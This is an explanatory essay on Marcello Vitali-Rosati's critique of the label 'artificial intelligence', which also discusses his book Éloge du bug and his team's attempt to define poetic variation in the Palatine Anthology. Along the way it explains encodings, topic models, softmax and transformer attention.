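# Marcello Vitali-Rosati's critique of the term "artificial intelligence"

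## Éloge du bug and its argument against technology that "just works"

Marcello Vitali-Rosati is a philosopher who teaches in the Department of French-language Literatures at the Université de Montréal and holds the Canada Research Chair in Digital Textualities. He studies how software, file formats and platforms change what people can write and know. The journal *Sens public* has published his work and hosts his blog.

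In a 2024 critique, Vitali-Rosati called the term "artificial intelligence" vague and said it keeps people asking whether humans or machines are superior. His book *Éloge du bug*, published the same year, covers a broader subject, the wish for technology that works without anyone having to think about it.

Vitali-Rosati published four related texts in 2024. His chapter on the opposition between humans and machines appeared in March, in a collection that Levin and Ollion edited for the publisher Hermann. On 15 April, he made his fullest case against the label "artificial intelligence" in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l'intelligence* (Vitali-Rosati, 2024), an article in *Sens public*. The book, *Éloge du bug: Être libre à l'époque du numérique* ("In Praise of the Bug: Being Free in the Digital Age"), followed on 7 May from Zones, an imprint of La Découverte. On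 27 November, he discussed how researchers use chatbots in an English blog post, *Scientific rationality, human fuzziness, and trendy corporate logic* (Vitali-Rosati, 2024). The article and the blog post contain the argument about the label, while the book presents the attitude to technology behind it.

### The functional imperative

The publisher's description of *Éloge du bug*, reproduced on legrandj.eu, opens with a smartphone advertising slogan, "Ça marche, c'est tout" ("it works, that's all"). Such slogans express what Vitali-Rosati calls the functional imperative (*impératif fonctionnel*), the demand that technology simply work, quickly and without questions. He opposes this demand by defending the bug, meaning any malfunction, because a bug interrupts people and makes them look at how a tool works.

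He builds each of the five chapters on a story. *Elogio del bug* (Debouy, 2024), the most detailed review of the book, lists stories including Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, Aladdin's lamp, Sergio Leone's *Once Upon a Time in the West*, Plato's *Symposium* and Henry Ford's *My Life and Work*. Vitali-Rosati confesses in the first sentence of the book that he has no smartphone.

Éloge du bug begins with Kafka's Gregor Samsa, who wakes up as a giant insect and still worries about being late for work. Everything in Samsa's day fails, and for Vitali-Rosati the target of the story is the demand for efficiency. His modern examples are electronic communication, Word, Zoom, the management of work and the handling of health data. According to Debouy, Vitali-Rosati regrets that in each case people have sacrificed other goods to efficiency, such as intellectual freedom and the right of access to data.

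This argument applies even when Word and Zoom work well. An office that chooses Zoom because it needs video calls also accepts a company, its terms of use and its idea of what a meeting is. If the office asks only whether the program works, nobody decides those things. *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug*, from Vitali-Rosati's own laboratory, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, described the result as a widespread delegation of political, ethical, cultural and social choices to private operators.

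Word shows the mechanism most clearly because it can be compared with earlier writing tools. In an interview with the Université de Montréal (2024), Vitali-Rosati recalled that Flaubert chose and trimmed his own quills and could not write unless they were right, and that Paul Valéry prepared his texts with an elaborate system of colour-coded cards. Writers once had their own notebooks, pens and inks, but nearly all of them now work in the same digital environment, whose formats suit document management better than literature. He said this conditions their writing in "telling and unfortunate ways". It's hard to say how much it has changed what they produce, and he gives no measurement.

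### Aladdin's lamp and the rhetoric of immateriality

The second chapter uses Aladdin to explain why people accepted all this so easily. He rubs a lamp and gets a wish without asking how the lamp works, and users treat the products of the GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) in the same way. The tools are simple, and users see neither how they work nor the worldview built into them. Vitali-Rosati's alternative is what he calls digital literacy. A literate user understands the digital environment well enough to choose it, and can also work out what he or she needs before a company offers to supply it. People who only choose among the options they are offered may stop noticing that someone selected those options.

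Vitali-Rosati had already put the point more bluntly in a talk at Niort. The abstract, in the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Keynote Speaker Conference at the Université catholique de l'Ouest* (2023), reads, "If it's intuitive it's dumb, if it's easy it's dangerous." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a light switch is intuitive and makes nobody less free. The slogan fits better when an easy interface hides a decision that users would dispute if they saw it, such as who may read their medical records.

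The third chapter deals with the "rhetoric of immateriality", the habit of talking about digital technology as if it had no physical existence, which helps to hide how it works. The word "cloud", for example, refers to buildings full of other people's computers. Vitali-Rosati traces the habit to a contempt for matter that he finds in Western culture since Plato, and he concludes that to be free, people have to take back the machines and files themselves, as well as the ideas about them. His remarks on quills and notebooks come from the same conviction. He told the Université de Montréal that the grain of the paper and the colour of the ink "are the stuff of writing".

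### Socrates and the garbled "é"

Plato returns in the fourth chapter, this time on the other side of the argument. The chapter opens with Socrates having a bug, as Vitali-Rosati puts it in a deliberately provocative phrase. This is most likely the scene early in the *Symposium* where Socrates, on his way to a dinner, stops in a neighbour's porch and stands thinking while the others start eating. Socrates also spoke of a *daimon*, an inner voice that never told him what to do and only held him back. For Vitali-Rosati, a bug holds people back in the same way. The notes to *Bug* (2024), an episode of the podcast High Theory with him, develop the comparison through the history of the word, which meant a mechanical fault before it meant a computer fault, and a spectre before it meant an insect. Like philosophy, a bug stops people in the middle of a task and leads them to question it.

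In one of his examples, which Debouy retells, a browser shows "Ã©dition" where the page should have "édition".

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and uses a table called an encoding to turn them back into letters. The letter é takes one byte in Latin-1, an older encoding for Western European languages, and two in UTF-8, which almost all websites now use. Unicode, the universal list of characters, gives é the number 233, or 11101001 in binary. UTF-8 fits those digits into the two-byte template 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, filling the x's from the right and padding with zeros on the left. The result is 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in base 16. If a browser decodes these bytes as Latin-1 by mistake, it reads each one as a whole character and displays Ã (C3) and © (A9) instead of é, although the file is undamaged.

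A user should learn from this bug at least that text on a screen is numbers plus a convention that people chose. For Debouy, the bug also teaches a political lesson by making users realise that French accents did not fit the first encoding systems, since English dominates digital environments.

That explanation skips a step, because the two encodings that clash here, Latin-1 and UTF-8, can both represent é. The English-centred system is ASCII, the American code from the 1960s that underlies them both, which has 128 places and no accented letters. Latin-1 and UTF-8 keep the ASCII values unchanged so that old files still work, which is why "dition" comes through intact while é breaks. A page in plain English also looks right even when the browser uses the wrong table, so English speakers, unlike French speakers, can go for years without meeting this bug. The political lesson therefore still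 holds after the correction, and is perhaps stronger.

The same chapter has a milder example, in which nothing breaks. Someone who moves to Linux, the free operating system, soon has to learn what a "distribution" is, because different groups put together their own versions of Linux and the newcomer must pick one. Linux is complicated enough that users have to make a choice that would have been made for them, without their noticing, on Windows or macOS.

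### The digital garden, and who has time for it

In the last chapter, Vitali-Rosati recommends a "digital garden", a set of connections, devices, applications and platforms that people choose to suit their own needs and views, much as they arrange a home. He prefers Epicurus, who taught in a garden, to Henry Ford, who thought that people became free by relying on machines. The digital garden is both shared and private. Free software, whose code anyone may read and change, matters here mainly because it shows that there are many models of how to do a thing and that users can act on them. In a May 2024 interview with the magazine *Usbek & Rica*, quoted in the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek&Rica*, he denied wanting to replace a digital "bad guy" with a "good guy" and said the idea is "not to have one digital world, but to have several".

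Debouy found the book provocative and stimulating. Her only complaint is that its gender-inclusive spelling makes the French tedious to read, and she doesn't test the book's claims. Much of the rest of the published response consists of interviews with the author, so there has been little discussion of the obvious objection.

One objection is that most people lack the time or skill to learn anything from a malfunction. Garbled text such as "Ã©dition" appears without an explanation, and the one given above requires some binary arithmetic and history. A reader who knows neither will reload the page or put up with the error. If freedom depends on tracing bugs to their source, few people may be able to attain it.

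Vitali-Rosati would probably grant the premise. In the Niort abstract he called thinking "difficult and tiring", and critical thinking even more so, and he remarked that being subjected is so much more relaxing. He would likely reply that freedom requires this effort and that people can share it. Literacy can be taught, and the garden is collective, so a newcomer to Linux can lean on others who have already solved the problem. His own team does some of this teaching. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities lists a workshop on the programming language Python "and its philosophy".

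The argument addresses a lack of skill better than a lack of time. A nurse whose records system fails mid-shift has patients waiting and little time to reflect on the software. A courier who gets jobs through an app can't live without a smartphone the way a professor can. The argument looks stronger as advice to institutions. A university or a hospital can employ people to ask what a program does with its data, and can choose software accordingly, without making every member of staff an expert. Vitali-Rosati's examples from work and health care suggest this use of the argument, though the book's subtitle and opening confession emphasize how a person lives.

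### From the book to AI

The book seems to say little about AI. Debouy reviews it chapter by chapter without mentioning the subject, which is also absent from the publisher's description and the High Theory notes. The book is about 200 pages long and dates from 2024, so it may still mention AI in passing. It does explain how people hand decisions to a few companies because the products work. Applying this account to AI requires a rough idea of the kinds of program involved.

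The most direct way to make a program do something clever is to write down the rules. In an expert system, people who know a field write them and the program applies them. This approach dominated the 1980s, as Vitali-Rosati recounts in the *Sens public* article, and it did badly with ordinary language, which is too complex for any list of rules. A trained model gets its rules from data instead. To build one that recognises handwritten digits, its makers supply many images with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match, without anyone writing a rule for what a 7 looks like. A large language model (LLM) is a trained model whose data is a very large body of text. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. ChatGPT,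 which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, is a chat service that runs on LLMs.

A chatbot is closer to Aladdin's lamp than Word is, because the user types a wish in plain words and gets a finished text. In Word, a company decides how a document looks and where the buttons are, while a chatbot, trained by a company, also supplies much of the wording. In the November blog post, Vitali-Rosati describes the workings of such applications as proprietary and "completely opaque", and his complaint there about corporate logic in research starts from the same point. Four months after the book came out, he made the connection himself. "What's problematic is the slickness of these algorithms," he told the Université de Montréal. He said their main purpose is to be useful, within "a worldview rooted in functionalism and productivity", which is another description of the functional imperative.

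He also praised writers who look for bugs. The French poet and playwright Milène Tournier asked ChatGPT for 27 definitions of *muraille de Chine*, the Great Wall of China, then repeatedly told it to shorten them until only the word "wall" was left. Vitali-Rosati sees this as an attempt to exhaust the algorithm by pushing it until it fails.

Tournier had to work for that failure, though, which points to a difficulty with the book's method. Readers can see at once that "Ã©dition" is an error, but a false sentence from a language model, in fluent and correctly accented French, looks just like a true one and doesn't interrupt them. Users have to suspect the fault before they can learn from it, which takes more time and skill than noticing a garbled letter.

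In the same interview, Vitali-Rosati said that LLMs "belong to a much longer tradition" that includes pastiche, plagiarism and Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. He still did not consider them a turning point for literature. He expected them to alter writing in the way that a spell checker or sharpening a quill does, and he thought that Microsoft Word had changed literature more.

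## The case against the words "artificial intelligence"

In the April 2024 article, Vitali-Rosati proposes "a kind of Copernican revolution" in the study of artificial intelligence. Researchers usually ask whether a machine can be intelligent. He wants them to ask instead what intelligence is, write a definition precise enough for a computer to run, and examine what that definition includes and leaves out. He had outlined the idea a year earlier in a talk. The talk's abstract, in the Canada Research Chair on Digital Textualities' *From Artificial Intelligence to Intelligence Definition Models* (2023), calls AI a vague notion that depends on an opposition between human and machine.

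### One label for unlike techniques

Vitali-Rosati writes that people have long used the label indiscriminately for methods that have little or nothing to do with each other. He mentions expert systems, programs that query structured data, networks trained to read handwritten digits, latent Dirichlet allocation and ChatGPT. He also quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who report that some researchers measure intelligence by likeness to human performance and others by rationality, roughly doing the right thing. Some look for it in internal reasoning and others in outward behaviour, so two people can both work on "AI" and disagree about what would count as success.

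Latent Dirichlet allocation is a method for finding topics in a collection of documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Suppose a document is 70% "sea" and 30% "law", and the word "ship" has a probability of 2% under "sea" and 0.1% under "law". The chance that any given word in the document is "ship" is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, or about 1.4%. The method ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same document, whereas a language model depends heavily on word order. Vitali-Rosati asks whether anyone can understand what is specific to GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, by grouping it with latent Dirichlet allocation, and the answer is clearly no.

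His other comparison is weaker. He asks what a digit recogniser has to do with ChatGPT, but the two have a lot in common, since both are neural networks trained on examples. Still, he isn't alone in finding the label too loose. The slides of *L'IA n'existe pas*, on the French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer's website, contain the same complaint, and Raus, Belluati and Auboussier (2025), in *La mise en débat de l'intelligence artificielle*, note that the term takes on new senses as computing advances.

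A broad word can still be useful. "Vehicle", for example, covers bicycles and lorries without misleading anyone. The European Union's AI Act needs a similarly broad word because when a program rejects someone's job application, that person has the same complaint whatever technique the program used. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Vitali-Rosati doesn't discuss the Act in the article, but he could answer that this definition never mentions intelligence or compares machines with people. Lawmakers could have written "inference system" throughout without losing anything. Even with this definition, the European Commission had to publish guidelines in 2025 on which programs count as AI systems.

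His argument is harder to defend now that single models do several of the jobs he listed separately. Lev Shadrin of the University of Innsbruck reports in a talk abstract from the International Association for Neo-Latin Studies (IANLS, 2026) that language models that also accept images read historical handwriting well without special training, in some cases about as well as systems built for the purpose. Hallenberg (2025) used fine-tuned language models to find recurring motifs in Greek love novels from the first to the fifteenth century, which is close to what people use topic models for.

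The best reply is that such programs already have a more exact name, "large language models", while "AI" will still cover route planners and expert systems that work quite differently. In the November post, Vitali-Rosati also objects to using one application for every purpose, because he thinks researchers should build a method for each piece of work. Shadrin, who finds the models' readings hard to control and reproduce, gives him some support. The complaint about the word therefore still holds, but the claim that the techniques have almost nothing in common is less true than it was in 2024.

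### From Gauss to GPT

Vitali-Rosati also denies that there has been a revolution. He finds today's hopes and worries about AI already in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He grants that computing power has grown enormously and that transformers, the network design behind current language models, are recent. (He dates them to 2015, but Google researchers introduced them in 2017, the year he gives in the November post.) But the theory is much older. Neural networks go back at least to the 1960s, and some of their mathematics to linear regression, which Gauss was using at the start of the nineteenth century.

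Linear regression fits a straight line, y = a + bx, to a set of points by finding the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)². Training a neural network also means adjusting numbers to reduce error, but a large language model has billions of them instead of two.

ChatGPT does resemble regression, but this proves less than Vitali-Rosati wants, because old mathematics can produce new results. ChatGPT can hold a conversation, which no fitted straight line could do. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his argument about vagueness. If ChatGPT descends from regression through older neural networks, it is closely related to the digit recogniser. The two arguments are consistent only if the continuity includes the methods that learn from data and excludes expert systems.

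### Tesler's theorem

Vitali-Rosati uses a misquotation to explain why AI excites people even though, in his view, the label is vague and the mathematics old. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet", and called this Tesler's theorem. People often cite it to describe the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Tesler later wrote on his website that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

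As Vitali-Rosati reads Hofstadter's version, human intelligence is fixed and machines try to catch up with it. When a program plays chess, people decide that real AI would need intuition. When another writes sonnets, they decide that it would need feelings. In Tesler's version, people define their own intelligence as whatever machines lack, so they have to change the definition each time machines gain one of the abilities it includes. Once machines play chess, intelligence becomes the ability to speak a language, then intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something), and then feeling.

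Tesler's sentence can be written as Iₜ = H \ Mₜ, where H is everything people can do and Mₜ is everything machines can do at time t. Intelligence at that time, Iₜ, is what remains of H after taking away Mₜ. It can only shrink as machines improve, and no machine can ever have it, because an ability stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine acquires it. The claim "machines are not intelligent" is then true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

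Vitali-Rosati overstates the difference between Hofstadter's and Tesler's versions by treating them as opposites. In both, people stop giving credit for a task once a machine can do it, and Tesler presented his sentence as a formulation of the AI effect. They differ in motive, since Hofstadter's wording suits an ambitious research field that is never satisfied, while Tesler's suits people guarding their status.

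Vitali-Rosati draws on Rosi Braidotti and Katherine Hayles, two theorists who question the special place of the human. He argues that people have long defined "man" against animals, women, other peoples, automata and now computers, each time to claim superiority, though what makes them superior usually stays vague. In his view, this contest for superiority starts with anthropomorphism, describing machines in terms that belong to human minds. It continues because of human exceptionalism, the view that humans have something essential that no machine or animal can have. The Research Lab on Digital Textualities' *Book launch* announces his March 2024 chapter, whose title translates as "The invention of the human: putting an end to the human–machine opposition".

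Alan Turing had noticed the same habit in 1950. In the paper that gave rise to the Turing test, he listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Vitali-Rosati adds that people who make such claims seldom define the missing ability. His example of hasty generalising is truth. A language model has no built-in notion of truth, but this is a weakness of one design and is weak evidence about machines in general, since anyone who searches a national library's catalogue for Proust's books will get a correct list.

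### Searle's undefined "meaning"

Vitali-Rosati's critique of the term doesn't commit him to the view that machines cannot think. He attacks one of the best-known arguments for that view, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room of 1980. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the answers that the rules prescribe. The answers read like a native speaker's to the people outside, but the person understands none of the Chinese. A computer also just follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the rules are syntax and meaning is more than syntax.

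Vitali-Rosati argues that Searle defines syntax but not meaning. Searle describes the rules exactly, but for meaning he relies on the reader's own feeling of understanding, so meaning ends up as everything that syntax is not. In Vitali-Rosati's view, the makers of language models did better because they had to use a definition that a computer could handle. They defined a word's meaning as its relation to the other words in a large body of text. Vitali-Rosati says only that this definition is clear and that a program built on it can hold a conversation, so other definitions may be just as good.

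This reply is too quick. People could tell water from oil long before anyone knew the chemistry, and Searle's readers can tell that they understand English and not Chinese. His argument needs only one clear case in which the program runs and understanding is missing. A better reply is that the case isn't clear, because the person in the room, who doesn't understand Chinese, is only one part of a system that includes the rule book. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand. Whether that settles the matter depends on what would count as understanding in such a strange case, and here his lack of a definition begins to weaken his argument.

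Unlike Turing, Vitali-Rosati believes that even consciousness could have a formal definition. His example is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns a system a degree of consciousness based on how far its parts work as a single whole. Vitali-Rosati reports that, in Tononi's preliminary results, some simple technologies are more conscious than complex neural networks. Other researchers dispute the theory, but Vitali-Rosati calls it a good definition because it is clear, formal and unambiguous.

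Those standards are too low, because "A thing is conscious if it weighs more than ten kilograms" meets all of them. A definition also has to fit the cases people care about, and for consciousness there is no agreed list of cases. For Vitali-Rosati's own project, on Greek poetry, scholars can at least draw up such a list.

### Three brothers and three courtesans

Vitali-Rosati wants to replace the pursuit of artificial intelligence with the definition model (*modèle de définition*), a precise, formal definition of a concept that researchers test by running it as an algorithm. Unlike Plato, he doesn't think a concept has one essence, so he accepts that it may have several good definitions. In the November post, he supports the definition model with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that science is whatever people understand well enough to teach to a computer.

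Vitali-Rosati and four colleagues, Dominic Forest, Elsa Bouchard, Mathilde Verstraete and Yann Audin, are trying this on the literary concept of variation. Their material is the Palatine Anthology, the core of the Greek Anthology. It holds about 4,000 epigrams by more than a hundred poets, gathered in Byzantium in the tenth century. Epigrams were at first short poems for tombs, walls or objects. They later became a literary genre, and learned poets showed their skill by rewriting their predecessors' epigrams. The classicist Sonya Tarán counted 120 groups of these variations.

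In epigram 13 of Book 6, three brothers dedicate their nets to the god Pan. Pigres catches birds, Damis four-footed animals and Cleitor fish, and the poet asks Pan to send each of them good hunting in return. Later poets reworked the epigram many times.

| Epigram | Poet | Dedication | Names from 6.13 | Wording from 6.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.13 | Leonidas of Tarentum, 4th–3rd century BC | Three brothers give nets to Pan | (original) | (original) |
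| 6.11 | Satrius, Roman period | Three brothers give nets to Pan | Yes | Mostly new |
| 6.12 | Julian the Egyptian, Byzantine period | Three brothers give nets to Pan | Yes | Mostly new |
| 6.17 | Pseudo-Lucian | Three courtesans give toys to Aphrodite | No | Largely kept |

The last poem is a parody. Each courtesan has her own sexual speciality, as each brother had his own prey, and the poet asks the goddess for profits to match. Vitali-Rosati says one could call it a variation of 6.13, though not of the same type as the others.

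In Greek, the first line of 6.13 has eight words. The parody, 6.17, keeps six of them, changing two from masculine to feminine, and replaces "nets" with "toys" and "brothers" with "courtesans". The serious rewritings, 6.11 and 6.12, keep the story and change most of the words. They qualify as variations if a variation tells the same story in different words, but only the parody qualifies if a variation reuses the sentences of an earlier poem. The scholar Pierre Laurens distinguishes rhetorical, stylistic and paradigmatic variations, and the team expects to need at least one definition for each type.

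### Testing a definition

The scholars on the team mark and classify the epigrams they consider variations. The team also writes a definition of variation and turns it into an algorithm. If the algorithm finds the poems that the scholars marked, Vitali-Rosati counts the definition as good.

In *Le projet Intelligence artificielle littéraire (IAL)*, Audin, Verstraete and colleagues (2024) describe a first round of experiments on the French translation of Book 6. Their keywords include the vector space model, a standard way of comparing texts. In its simplest form, a program turns each text into a list of word counts and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| |B|). The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

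One-line English summaries show how this works. Not counting the word "to", "Three brothers dedicate nets to Pan" and "Pan receives three brothers' nets" have five words each and share four, which gives 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. "Three courtesans dedicate toys to Aphrodite" shares only two words with the first summary and scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewriting counts as a variation but the parody doesn't. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 includes the parody, but also "Three sisters dedicate wool to Athena", an invented dedication that has nothing to do with Pan's nets.

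The team has encountered both difficulties. At a workshop in January 2025, participants discussed how much similarity is enough, how to tell a variation from a topos (a stock theme), and what to do when only part of an epigram varies (Canada Research Chair on Digital Textualities, *IAL Workshop with Marianne Reboul*, 2025).

Working from a translation adds another problem. The Greek has the same verb for "dedicated" in the first lines of 6.13 and 6.17, but the French version that Vitali-Rosati quotes has "ont consacré" in one and "offrent" in the other, so a program that counts French words misses the repetition. At the workshop, the team tried tools that work on the Greek itself, including a version of the language model BERT trained on Ancient Greek and a lemmatizer, which reduces words to their dictionary forms and so should treat the masculine and feminine of "three" as one word.

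The Research Lab on Digital Textualities promises that an algorithm able to find "without fail" all the variations already marked will "understand" the concept. Taken literally, this test is far too easy. A program that stores the scholars' list would pass, and so would one that answers "yes" to every pair of poems, since every true variation is among the 7,998,000 pairs that 4,000 epigrams make. A serious test has to count false alarms and use poems that the team didn't consult when writing the definition. For instance, the team could work on Book 6 and test on another book. Vitali-Rosati partly answers this objection, because he asks for criteria that decide whether any two epigrams are variations, and a stored list can't judge a new pair.

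Vitali-Rosati contrasts his project with other researchers' use of algorithms to discover new parallels in Greek texts. If they judge such a program by whether a Hellenist agrees with it, he says, they set up another contest between human and machine without having defined a variation. His own team also compares its algorithms with the judgement of Hellenists, so the projects must differ in how they respond to a mismatch. Someone building a search tool would fix the program, whereas Vitali-Rosati would also reconsider the definition. If the program kept rejecting 6.17, his team might decide that parody is a separate type and explain why.

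This treats the bug, an idea from his book, as a research method. According to the summary of a March 2026 talk in the Research Lab on Digital Textualities' *Seminar in Honor of Jean-Guy Meunier* (2026), computers are valuable because they make people waste time formulating their ideas rigorously, and if the models don't work at all, "that's even better". By July, the team was comparing older language-processing techniques with BERT-based models. The Research Lab on Digital Textualities' *The Lab at the annual DH Conference in Daejeon* (2026) calls the gap between computed similarity and the similarity philologists see "itself a valuable result", but gives no success rate or finished definition.

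If success confirms the definition and failure is valuable too, it's hard to see what result would count against the project. Failure teaches something only when the team can say which poems the program misjudged and how they changed the definition afterwards. BERT makes that difficult because it can score two poems as similar without anyone being able to say why. Its standard of similarity is formal and gives the same answer each time, but it consists of millions of learned numbers that a philologist can't read. The team says, however, that it wants models scholars can interpret, which favours the simpler techniques even if they find fewer variations.

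Similarity may also come in degrees. For *Verse, Variation, and Meaning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of verses from Byzantine Greek book epigrams and graded how alike they were. If variation works the same way, a yes-or-no definition will impose a sharp cutoff where readers see gradual differences. Vitali-Rosati could accept a graded definition without conceding much, since a rule that scores a pair of poems can be as precise as one that classifies the pair as variations or not.

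## ChatGPT and the phrase "generative AI"

People use "generative AI" for systems that produce text, images or other media. In the November 2024 blog post, Vitali-Rosati calls the expression strange and says people use it wrongly. He thinks it suggests that machines couldn't produce anything new before transformers appeared in 2017. He replies that machines have always produced new things. A calculator given 1 + 1, for example, returns 2, which was not in the input.

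His second example is harder to guess. The post now displays it without its fraction bar, as a run of e's and digits, but he gives his calculator's answer, 0.704931082. A likely reconstruction is:

e⁵ / (e⁻² + e⁴ + e⁵ + e²) = 148.413 / 210.536 ≈ 0.70493

This has the form of softmax, the step that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. If a model gives four possible next tokens the scores −2, 4, 5 and 2, their probabilities are about 0.1%, 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%. If he had this in mind, it is a good joke, because the dull sum on his calculator is one that ChatGPT performs for every token it writes.

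The example relies on a loose sense of "new", and most people who say "generative" only mean that the output is a text or a picture. The word also has a technical sense in statistics, which Vitali-Rosati doesn't discuss. A generative model describes how the data could have arisen, so researchers can draw new examples from it, while a discriminative model only assigns labels. A program that reads handwritten digits is usually discriminative, since it can tell a 7 from a 1 but can't draw either. By this standard ChatGPT is generative and a calculator isn't. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in texts, is also generative and dates from 2003. He is therefore right that generative models are older than transformers, but in the technical sense the word doesn't fit every calculation.

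In a note to the April article, Vitali-Rosati gives "generative" another meaning. For the linguist Noam Chomsky, a generative grammar starts from universal rules and derives languages from them. Vitali-Rosati says the word has come to mean the reverse in AI, where the program starts from examples and generates rules from them. That describes how a language model learns, but few people mean this when they talk about generative AI.

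His history of AI is also somewhat at odds with his complaint in April that the label lumps unlike things together. To show that AI did not begin in 2017, he dates it to the start of computer science and then finds forerunners in Leibniz, Pascal, Llull and even Pythagoras, which makes the category even broader.

### Babbling and eclipses

Turing had already answered the complaint that machines never do anything new. He said they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. Vitali-Rosati concludes that the interesting question is what excites people, and why. People are indifferent to a program that calculates the exact time of the next solar eclipse but excited by "a chatbot that babbles in natural language".

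Part of his explanation is that people speak without being able to say how they do it, which makes speech hard to program, whereas mathematicians can state the rules of addition exactly. He calls the first ability "human fuzziness" and the second "scientific rationality", and he considers the second the really intelligent part of people. The distinction is less clear in practice, since most children learn to add by rote.

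The rest of his explanation is what he calls "trendy corporate logic", the habit of judging science by quick, usable results. A researcher who uses ChatGPT saves time, publishes more and has a longer CV, while scientific knowledge is "very hard to sell". This is the functional imperative he describes in his book, applied to universities.

Corporate logic explains why companies promote chatbots and why an overworked academic uses one, but it explains less well why people play with them at home. A chatbot can help with tasks as varied as writing a letter to the landlord, whereas an eclipse program answers one question that most people seldom ask. Familiarity probably matters too, because astronomers have predicted eclipses since antiquity and few people marvel at predictions that were routine before they were born.

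Vitali-Rosati also reads Turing as a satirist. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Vitali-Rosati takes Turing to mean that a machine can certainly manage small talk, if that is what people value most, because "humans are really dumb". Turing's sample dialogue gives this reading some support. When the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the respondent waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A fast, correct answer would expose a machine. But Turing also seriously predicted that, in about fifty years, average judges would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, so the paper can't be only a joke. SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, lists a July 2025 talk by Vitali-Rosati that continues the joke in its title, "Can Human Beings Think?"

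### What attention computes

Vitali-Rosati does want scholars to study language models. He goes through their workings step by step in the post. A program cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers that places it near tokens with similar uses. Attention then adjusts each vector to its context, further layers transform it, and softmax produces the probabilities. In his example, the model continues "Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at 50%, "France" at 40% and "Europe" at 7%. (He says the vectors have as many dimensions as the model has parameters, but they have far fewer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and vectors of 12,288 numbers.)

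The attention step interests him most. For each token the model calculates a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what the token needs from its context, the key what it can offer other tokens, and the value what it passes on when a query and a key match. The formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key to measure how well they match, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division by √dₖ, long vectors would produce large scores, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token.

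Suppose that in the phrase "the river bank", "bank" has the query (1, 0), "river" has the key (1, 0) and "the" has the key (0, 1). For simplicity, this example ignores the weight that "bank" gives to itself. The query matches "river" with a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and "the" with a score of 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. If the value of "river" is (3, 0) and that of "the" is (0, 3), the output is 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.33 × (0, 3) = (2.01, 0.99). The model adds this to the vector for "bank", which moves it towards "river". In a real model, these numbers come from training.

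In the April article, Vitali-Rosati treats this formula as a definition of part of human intelligence, on the grounds that it describes meaning as emerging from relations in which some words count for more than others. But the formula is only a weighted average, and he reports there that Google's researchers wanted to make computation more efficient. Someone who objects to describing machines in mental terms should be wary of turning one of those terms into a theory of the mind.

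His argument is stronger when he links the models' relational definition of meaning to structuralism, which treats a language as a closed system. In the November post, he takes the models' fluency as partial support for that view, but concedes that a child learns from far less text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times the 100 million words a child may hear by the age of thirteen. The models' fluency may therefore reveal little to linguists about how people produce language.

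Linguists can test such ideas directly. Chomsky had argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and on distorted versions that resemble no human language, such as English with the words shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which is evidence against Chomsky's claim. The study is a good example of the research Vitali-Rosati recommends.

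### The definition of intelligence in ChatGPT

In April, Vitali-Rosati applied his idea of definition models to ChatGPT and asked what definition of intelligence it implements. His rough answer is the ability to follow any series of words with another that is highly likely to come next, respecting word order and giving more weight to the important words. The result must also suit the expectations and linguistic manners of a Western public.

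He understands alignment as that last condition. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make its models useful, OpenAI hired people to write good answers and rank the models' attempts, then trained the models towards the answers that ranked highest. Vitali-Rosati says this training smooths ChatGPT's writing into politically acceptable, predictable remarks. He told the Université de Montréal that literature looks for "points of friction", which this smoothing would remove.

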